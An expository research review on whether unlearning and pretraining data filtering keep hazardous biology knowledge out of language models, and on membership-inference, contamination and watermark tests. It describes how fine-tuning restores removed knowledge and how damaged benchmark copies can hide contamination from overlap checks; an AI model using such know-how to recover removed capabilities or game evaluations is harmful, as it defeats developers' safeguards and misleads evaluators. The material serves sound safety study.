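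The choice of text is the likely explanation. Dang and colleagues had also used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so unlearning had, by design, kept the model's activity on such articles unchanged, and more training on them had no damage to repair. Doshi and Stickland had also used Wikipedia articles as the retain set for WMDP, but their models became worse at predicting OpenWebText. For Llama with RMU, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 13.6 to 16.5. Training on web pages could therefore undo some of the damage, and it seems to have removed the block on biology too. OpenWebText also isn't completely unrelated to biology, since a general web collection contains pages about health and science.

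Neither study tested this explanation directly, and it may not apply to every unlearning method, since O'Brien and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking. Dang and colleagues trained only a small addition to the model's weights (LoRA), but that can't fully explain their result, because the same kind of training restored the knowledge when the text was relevant. The safest assumption for developers is that ordinary fine-tuning may undo unlearning unless the text closely resembles the retain set.

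### Indirect examples and planted facts

The evidence also seems to conflict on indirect examples, which concern the same kind of thing as the forgotten facts but don't contain them. Deeb and Roger recovered almost all the forgotten facts by training on independent ones. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests, training on a few cybersecurity texts raised a model's biology score from 26.8 to 58.1 percent. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, training the larger RMU model on the retained authors raised its score for the forgotten authors only from 0.054 to 0.123. When the training also included the forgotten authors, the score reached 0.755.

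One likely cause is the source of the facts. WMDP tests knowledge that models picked up in pretraining, while TOFU tests facts about fictitious authors that researchers add by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger compared the two kinds of fact directly. For the birthdays they added by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35 percent with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on them after the same retraining. If the original model was right nearly every time, as expected after it was taught the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35 percent is close to complete removal.

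The test can recover planted birthdays, as it did when Deeb and Roger had locked them into the first half of the network, so the low rates suggest that two of the methods removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which later training can easily reverse. A pretraining fact usually appears in many wordings and contexts over a long period, so the model may store it in more places.

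The origin of the facts doesn't fully explain how much knowledge returns. The smaller RMU model in Chen and colleagues' study recovered a lot from the retained authors, rising from 0.105 to 0.412, although its facts were planted too. The unlearning method and the model evidently matter as well. Deeb and Roger also had only one set of planted facts, and their result was sensitive to how they built it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining brought the information back. A reviewer asked about duplicates, and after Deeb and Roger removed them, most of the information stayed lost with two of the three methods.

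Success on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove dangerous knowledge a model learned in pretraining. It is more relevant to a company that has fine-tuned a model on customer records and must now delete some of them, because those facts were also added through fine-tuning.

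## Teaching a model whose training data were filtered

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can teach it a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but the fine-tuning text has to supply the facts because the model never learned them. This usually takes more training than restoring knowledge that unlearning has only hidden, so researchers use the amount of training needed as a measure of how much knowledge a model lacks.

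### The cost of learning as a measure

To put a number on this, researchers fine-tune a model on the excluded subject until it predicts text about it as well as an unfiltered model does. Let L(θ, n) be the loss of model θ on new text about the subject after fine-tuning on n tokens, and let θ_full be a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. The cost of learning is the smallest n for which

L(θ, n) ≤ L(θ_full, 0).

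If an unlearned model needs far fewer tokens than a filtered one to learn the excluded knowledge, it must have kept some of that knowledge. Token counts are informative only when compared within one experiment, because they depend on the fine-tuning text, the learning rate and the size of the gap. Models trained on filtered data needed about 85 million tokens in one of the experiments below and 0.1 million in another.

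### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest language models in any of these experiments. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific papers and instructions. The researchers excluded the biology that WMDP tests.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted technical terms from a collection of papers that includes the ones behind WMDP's biology questions. The researchers kept the 6,178 terms that met a threshold: at least 40 percent of a term's occurrences in their labelled biology papers had to come from this collection. Any document with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage, where the researchers used a small classifier to decide whether to discard it. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged in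 the first stage, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

In a test on labelled documents, the keywords flagged 98 percent of the relevant ones, but 56 percent of the documents they flagged were harmless. Adding the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 percent.

Running both stages on all the data added 0.83 percent to the computing operations used in training. The increase in chip time was larger, as the filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, nearly a fifth of the chip-hours needed to train one model. But a developer has to filter the data only once and can then train several models on the result.

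### Questions that a model can guess

WMDP's biology questions have four options, so random guessing should score 25 percent. But the right answer is often the longest, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. Three language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the options. A different model, trained on strictly filtered data, scored 40 percent on the full benchmark, which is lower than always choosing the longest option, so its score may not reflect knowledge of biology.

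The researchers corrected for this in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Some of the dropped questions may have tested real knowledge, because a model that knows biology can sometimes recognize the one true statement among four. The other correction was to hide the options. The researchers computed how likely the model was to continue the question with each answer a, adjusted for the answer's length |a|,

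score(a) = log p(a | question) / |a|,

and counted the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above".

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the last stage | Corrected multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
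| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were visible, they scored about 10 points above chance, either because they had some relevant knowledge or because the corrected questions still contained clues. One attack suggests that clues were part of the reason. The researchers searched for changes to the models' internal activity that would make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. These changes raised scores on other questions when the options were visible but not when they were hidden, so they probably made the models better at guessing.

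A filtered model could also score low because it was less familiar with multiple-choice tests. To check, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the papers from which they had drawn the keywords, in two passes totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The papers probably contained many of the answers, since they included some that the test questions were based on. Even so, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards added after training.

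Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking, but the same amount of this training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This was the clearest sign that the filtered models lacked the excluded knowledge, even in a hidden form that training could uncover.

A model that resists training on 305 million tokens can still learn the subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret this figure as the amount of training that restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount is small in absolute terms, and write that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

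They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, noting that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. That figure probably overstates the cost of the text, because it includes the expert-written questions, and the text they used for fine-tuning consists of published papers. Text about genuinely dangerous methods could be much harder to obtain, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

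The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the collection of papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with much of the content replaced by school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training. The models then seemed to learn the real subject slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often even raised the models' scores.

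O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent set of false beliefs. Another possible reason is that the rewritten papers still contained some true statements.

### What happens to documents that the filter misses

A filter that catches 98 percent of relevant documents still misses about 20,000 out of every million. Rathi and Radford tested how much such errors matter for their token filter. They flipped a share r of the classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, so the new error rate was

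e = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r.

Flipping one decision in ten, for example, raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. Extra errors weakened the filter by less and less as they accumulated. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold, so that it removes more text and misses less of what it should catch. This worked in large enough models, but it also made them worse at everything else.

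Real classifiers don't make errors at random. They may miss a whole subfield, or do well on test documents and badly on web pages. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Anthropic. A classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on AI-written test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

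In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead let the model train on the excluded subject but confine what it learns to weights that the developer can delete. They reserve a small share of each layer's weights for the subject. When the model trains on a text labelled as being about the subject, only the reserved weights change. For some of the texts known to be harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other texts, including any that the classifier missed, train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

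The advantage over filtering is that missed texts do less damage. Once the reserved weights have specialized in a subject, unlabelled texts about it mostly change those weights too. The researchers measured what escapes into the rest of the model as

leakage = (tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (tokens that the labels missed).

In one test, researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the excluded subject, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7 percent. With filtering, leakage is always 100 percent, because the model learns normally from every missed token.

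Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If this trend continues, the method will suit large models better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow, which would mean larger models need more accurate filters.

They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much fine-tuning on biology the model needed to match one trained on everything.

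| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million |

The model with removable weights resisted fine-tuning as well as the strictly filtered model did, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. Its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less computing power.

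*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion weights, with a separate removable module for each subject. When every text had a correct label, the method did about as well as filtering. The researchers then hid half the labels from a model with 800 million weights. After they removed the modules, it predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. The modules clearly helped, but a model at 60 percent still has a lot of the knowledge, so good labels are still necessary.

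### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used filtered-out medical documents to train a model against the subject. They first removed the most medical documents, which held 20 percent of the tokens, from a corpus of educational web pages. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

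Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its other abilities. Here the damage was small, possibly because ordinary training between the suppression steps maintained those abilities. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
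|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model took about 20 times as many tokens to learn the excluded knowledge. But the total, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01 percent of its pretraining data, and fine-tuning overcame every suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

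The fine-tuning needed here looks surprisingly small next to the 7,000-fold setback in computing power that Rathi and Radford measured for token filtering. A model can be far behind in a subject and still catch up quickly, because it has already learned the language and much of the neighbouring science. The measure, loss on medical papers, probably also exaggerates how much the models learned, since loss can fall as a model adapts to the papers' style, before it has learned much medicine. After fine-tuning, the largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, though no worse than the token-filtered one.

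Another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows why testing a model before fine-tuning can mislead. Training software keeps a running record of recent changes to the weights and uses it to calculate the next ones. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared a record, the model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

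Suppression also increases the damage from classifier errors. When a filter wrongly removes a harmless document, the model doesn't learn from it. If suppression then uses the same document, the model is trained to get worse at its contents. If the filter misses a medical document, that document is left out of the suppression set, so suppression can counteract it only if the effect spreads to related text.

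### Larger models and determined teachers

Larger models lose more from filtering, but they also learn faster from each example. They lose more because more of their ability in a subject comes from reading about it specifically and less from general language skills. Roland and colleagues found that this loss kept growing with model size up to 5 billion weights.

It is unclear whether filtering becomes easier or harder to undo as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, filtering alone was slightly easier to undo in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to restore what filtering had removed. Even for the largest, though, the computing cost less than 80 dollars.

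Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in very large models if such models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. None of the language models in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion weights, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. The results therefore can't show whether filtering would work better or worse on the leading models.

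At these prices, the cost of computing power won't stop someone determined to teach a model the excluded knowledge, but a lack of suitable data might. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out some families of viruses mostly affected predictions about those families, so a model needs data from a family to predict it well. They conclude that controlling access to such data may be necessary as well as filtering. But they also found that fine-tuning on permitted data about non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability. They measured how well the models predict the properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet converts such scores into a risk of harm.

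Filtering also can't stop someone from supplying the missing facts in the prompt, as the open-book experiment showed, but it can make other safeguards easier to add. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Models trained on data with whole documents removed learned this less well and often refused harmless requests too.

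### The cost to legitimate science

The general benchmarks in these studies show little damage, but they are a weak test of what a researcher would lose. More than half of the documents flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' keywords were harmless, and a virologist might need many of them. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may affect models in ways standard benchmarks don't detect. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine made correct answers to biology questions less likely, and suppression lowered their probability further.

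Better classifiers can save harmless documents from removal, but they can't separate the good uses of a piece of knowledge from the bad ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking and defending computer systems, which draw on much of the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to cleanly separate subjects that overlap this much. Their modules offer a partial solution, because a developer could keep a module switched on for approved researchers and delete it from any version released with open weights.

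### What developers have disclosed

Evidence from the leading laboratories would help, since they train much larger models, but they describe their filtering mostly in general terms. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 mentions filters for personal information and safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content, but not how much they removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, lists the removal of duplicates and sexual content but leaves filters designed for individual harms to future work.

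Anthropic published more detail in 2025. Chen and colleagues report that their filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because it removes a third of the model's lead over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

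The questions came from WMDP, so part of the remaining lead may be due to clues in the answer options. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers' model documentation often omits how much data they filtered and how much computing power this took. Without those figures and a fine-tuning test, outsiders can't tell whether a commercial filter works as well as the experimental ones.

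## Testing whether a model has seen particular data

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can still test the finished model for signs that it saw a particular text or dataset. A newspaper might want to know whether a company used its archive, and an evaluator might want to know whether a model had read an exam before taking it. The main tests need different things and give different kinds of answer:

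| Test | What the tester needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A text, the probabilities the model gives its tokens, and similar texts the model has not seen | A score for each text |
| Order | A whole dataset in its published order, and token probabilities | A p-value for the dataset |
| Completion | The start of a text, and the model's continuation | A match or no match |
| Old and fresh questions | Two equally hard sets of questions, from before and after the training data end | A gap between two scores |
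| Planted mark | A secret mark put into the data before publication, and the model's likeliest next tokens | A p-value for the mark |

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong from a model that never saw the data.

### Likelihood tests

Training on a text usually raises the probability that the model assigns to it. The simplest form of membership inference therefore computes a text's average log-probability and counts the text as seen if the result is above a threshold. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was never trained on them. Researchers have tried to correct for this by subtracting another model's score, dividing by the size of the compressed text, or comparing the text with slightly altered copies.

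Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens the model found most surprising. An unseen text probably contains a few words that the model did not expect at all, while a text from the training data probably has fewer. Their test, Min-K% Prob, is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. They set k to 20. In a sentence of ten tokens, the test uses the two least likely. If the model gave these probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, the score is (−2.3 − 3.0) / 2, or about −2.6. If it gave them 0.01 and 0.002, the score is about −5.4. With a threshold of −4, the first sentence counts as seen and the second does not.

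The researchers tested Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 or later, which the models could not have read. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier test.

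The researchers then applied the test to GPT-3 and 100 copyrighted books from a known collection of pirated texts. For nearly 90 of the books, it classified more than half of the excerpts as training data. But they had set the threshold by comparing books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized with books first published in 2023, so the test may partly measure how old a book's language is.

### Why the tests are weak on large models

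Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the difference in dates by taking seen and unseen texts from the same collection. They used the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Five tests, including Min-K% Prob, almost always had an AUC below 0.6. The exception was computer code, where the best result was about 0.72. Duan and colleagues attributed the poor results to the models' single pass over the training data and the blurred boundary between seen and unseen text. They thought earlier tests had appeared to succeed because the seen and unseen texts differed in date.

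Developers usually train a large model on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text changes the weights very little. In models trained on the same data several times, tests for whether the model had seen a particular text worked better with each pass.

An unseen text often consists largely of phrases that the model has seen. On average, over 30 percent of the seven-word runs in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. For code, the figure was 77 percent. When the researchers kept only unseen texts with little overlap, the AUC rose to as much as 0.79 for medical papers and 0.91 for code, but this selection also made the unseen texts a different kind of text from the seen ones.

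The tests can also miss near-copies of training texts. The researchers replaced one token in each of a set of training texts with a random one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of unseen texts, one test flagged less than 1 percent of the altered texts. Replacing some words with others of similar meaning also hid most of the copies. These tests would therefore miss most semantic duplicates.

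**Comparison sets that differ in date.** For the largest Pythia model, the best test had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia, which rose to 0.796 when Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen articles with ones written after August 2023. New articles contain new names and topics, so a test can distinguish them from older ones without detecting anything about training. This probably explains much of Shi and colleagues' success, although Duan and colleagues could not reproduce Shi's experiments closely enough to be sure. It would also explain why Min-K% Prob did almost as well on WikiMIA articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, since paraphrasing changes the wording but not the events.

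WikiMIA is still in use. *Gap-K%* (2026), which presents a successor to Min-K% Prob, reports results on both WikiMIA and the benchmark Duan and colleagues built without WikiMIA's difference in dates.

### The strongest test so far

These failures could have meant only that the tests were crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack, which is normally far too expensive for language models. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of them have seen any given text. The score for text x compares the two groups:

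Λ(x) = p(target model's loss on x | trained on x) / p(target model's loss on x | not trained on x).

A score of 1 means the evidence favours neither answer. This method corrects for how hard each text is to predict, because it measures how much difference training makes for that text.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models for each main test. When the target model had trained on its data once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The largest model scored 0.553. Detection improved with more passes over the data, as in Duan and colleagues' study. A 44-million-weight model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect than early ones.

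An outsider could not run this test on a commercial model, because it requires a large sample of the same kind of training data and the means to train many similar models. Its results are best read as a rough upper limit on how well the simpler tests can work. No one has tried it on a model close to the size of today's leading ones. Larger models were easier to test when trained on the same amount of data, but developers usually train larger models on more data.

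In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) still describe most membership tests on pretrained language models as close to chance. This is consistent with the success Lu and colleagues had with students of a teacher that saw confidential records, because they tested a short later stage of training and had access to both the teacher and the student's starting model.

### When most alarms are false

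A test can look respectable and still give mostly false alarms if few of the texts were in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 texts, of which 100 were. The test detects 20 percent of the seen texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the unseen ones. It therefore flags 20 seen texts and 99 unseen ones, so only 20 of the 119 alarms, or about 17 percent, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

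where π is the share of texts that the model has seen, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For 90 percent of the alarms to be right in this example, the test could wrongly flag only about one unseen text in 4,500.

Even a detection rate of 20 percent is optimistic. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 would detect only about 6 percent of the texts the model had seen at that false-alarm rate.

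In one of Hayes and colleagues' tests, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were in the training data. But half of all the candidates were, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If 1 percent of the candidates had been in the training data, only about 2.4 percent of the texts with scores that high would have been in it.

Testing many texts together gives a much stronger signal. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models only when it is done this way. Suppose seen texts score higher than unseen ones by a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUC of only 0.53. Between the averages of 10,000 suspected texts and 10,000 unseen ones, that difference is about seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. But with that many texts, a small difference in date or subject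 also becomes highly significant. The publisher would therefore need unseen articles from the same years and the same writers, such as unpublished drafts, and even those may differ in style.

### The order of a dataset

Some datasets can be compared with reordered copies of themselves to test whether a model has seen them. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for benchmarks, because the order of questions in most of them has no meaning. A model that was never trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If it does, the file was probably in its training data.

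The tester joins the questions into one long text, computes its log-probability, then shuffles the questions and repeats this m times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders with a higher log-probability) / (m + 1).

If the published order beats all of 99 shuffled ones, p is 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, the researchers cut the dataset into about 50 blocks and shuffle the questions only within each block. For each block they calculate

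s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders),

and use a standard statistical test to check whether the average of s is above zero. A model with no knowledge of the file should give values that average zero.

Oren and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.4 billion weights they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark files, varying the number of copies of each file. With ten copies, the p-values were 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. With a single copy, they were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect the files. The test began to work at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

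They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. If no model were contaminated, 31 tests would have about a 3 percent chance of producing at least one p-value that low, so the result is suspicious but does not prove contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several, including a set of paraphrase questions, in the chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

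The false-alarm rate is correct only if the published order is arbitrary. Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates can make the order easier to predict. Oren and colleagues suspect this problem in at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, and they ask benchmark publishers to shuffle the questions first. The test also misses paraphrases of individual questions and any leak that changes the order, such as questions posted one by one on a forum. It needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

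### Completing a text that was removed

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the start of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a long exact match doesn't prove that the text was in the training data, even though such a match is very unlikely to be luck.

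In one experiment, researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-weight model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models still reproduced up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences word for word.

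The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Copies with one changed character had survived the deletion, and the model had learned the standard wording from many such copies. When the researchers deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence, the share fell to about 1 percent. Much of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the design with a 1-billion-weight Olmo 2 model and reports that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

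These results make it hard to define "in the training data". Developers and researchers usually count a text as included if it shares a run of n tokens with some training document. Setting n to 50 excludes texts that the model can recite, but a very small n includes almost everything, since even an unseen Wikipedia article shares many seven-word runs with the data.

Liu and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the definition. They chose recent texts the models could not have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions each time. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked, because it changes how the software divides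 words into tokens. A dishonest developer could use such data to train a model on a benchmark and truthfully report that the training data shared no long run of tokens with the benchmark.

A successful completion is good evidence that the content reached the model, but weak evidence about which document it came from. A newspaper can't use it to prove that a company ignored the newspaper's opt-out, because the company may have collected copies of the articles reposted on other sites. But a developer who wanted to exclude the content, whatever its source, can conclude that the filter failed.

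A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their test had correctly identified as training data. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

### Old questions and fresh ones

An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If both sets are equally hard, a lower score on the newer questions suggests that the model had seen some of the older ones or their answers. This test requires only the model's answers. It can detect paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies, because it measures their effect on the score.

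It is hard to make the old and fresh question sets equally difficult. One solution is to also test an older model trained before either set appeared. Suppose the new model scores 80 percent on the old questions and 65 percent on the fresh ones, while the older model scores 50 and 45 percent. The older model's 5-point gap reflects a difference in difficulty, which leaves 10 points of the new model's 15-point gap unexplained. This assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for both models, which may not be true if one is much stronger. People can also serve as the comparison. For LiveBrowseComp, they found the old and recent questions about equally hard.

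Even a clear gap doesn't prove that the test leaked. A model may know more about older subjects because people have written more about them. Song and colleagues garble old questions instead of writing new ones and treat any rise in the score as a sign of contamination, but that inference is much less direct.

### Marks planted in advance

All these tests estimate how a model would behave if it had not been trained on the data, and the estimate is often wrong. Someone who has not yet published a dataset can avoid this problem by adding a random mark to it. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random codes, picks one at random to put in its archive, and keeps the other 999 secret. For a model that was not trained on the archive, each code is equally likely to get the highest probability. If the model gives the highest probability to the code in the archive, the p-value is exactly 1 in 1,000.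 This holds whatever the model's architecture or other training data, because the publisher chose the code at random.

The code has to stay secret, unlike the BIG-bench canary string. A plain code also has to appear in the data, so a developer might remove it as a duplicate or stop the model from repeating it.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) found a way to plant a secret in a model without putting it in the training data. The secret was a random prompt of 256 tokens paired with a random response of up to ten. They used their own model to search for other texts that would change the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret. They scattered these texts through the training data, making up less than 0.005 percent of its tokens.

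To test a suspected model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely next tokens. The response is random, so a model that never saw the data includes any given token with probability ℓ/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The number of correct tokens therefore follows a binomial distribution. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and ℓ = 20, the probability is about 1 in 2,500 for one token and about 10⁻¹⁷ for all five tokens of a response.

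The table shows the results for a model with 1.4 billion weights:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob on 1,000 ordinary training texts | 0.02 |
| Min-K% Prob on four secret sequences | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Earlier canary test on four secret sequences | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Bouaziz and colleagues' test on four secret sequences | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

The planted texts did not noticeably change the models' scores on general benchmarks. Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't remove the secret, although the smallest model, with 135 million weights, had hardly learned it.

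The method's main weakness is that the planted texts look like gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues found that an ordinary quality filter, or one that removes text a model predicts very poorly, could catch them. The owner also has to guess which tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) the developer will use. When the tokenizer was wrong, 59 percent of the response tokens were still among a model's top 20 predictions, but the exact false-alarm rate no longer applied. The method can't protect anything that is already public.

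### Fingerprints that survive distillation

A company can also mark its model's outputs to tell later whether someone trained another model on them. Most methods start from a watermark that divides the vocabulary in two. At each step, a secret key and the last two tokens determine which half is "green", and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Because the division keeps changing, readers don't notice the preference. A model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker form of it.

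To test a suspected student, the company measures how much probability it gives to green tokens, averaged over n contexts that end in different pairs of tokens. A student that has not learned from the teacher should average 0.5, because its choices have nothing to do with the key. If the observed average is g, then

p ≤ exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With 10,000 contexts and an average of 0.52, p is at most about 0.0003. With an average of 0.51, the bound rises to 0.14, which is too high to be convincing. If the company can't see the student's weights, it can sample one token after each context and count the green ones.

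A stronger watermark is easier to detect in a student but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this cost by favouring green tokens that a small stand-in for the student already considers likely. If q is the probability that the stand-in gives a token, and L is its total probability for all green tokens, the token's score changes in proportion to

q × (1 − L) if it is green, and −q × L if it is not.

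An implausible green word therefore gets almost no boost. The ordinary watermark boosts it as much as any other green word, which can make the text worse while teaching the student model little.

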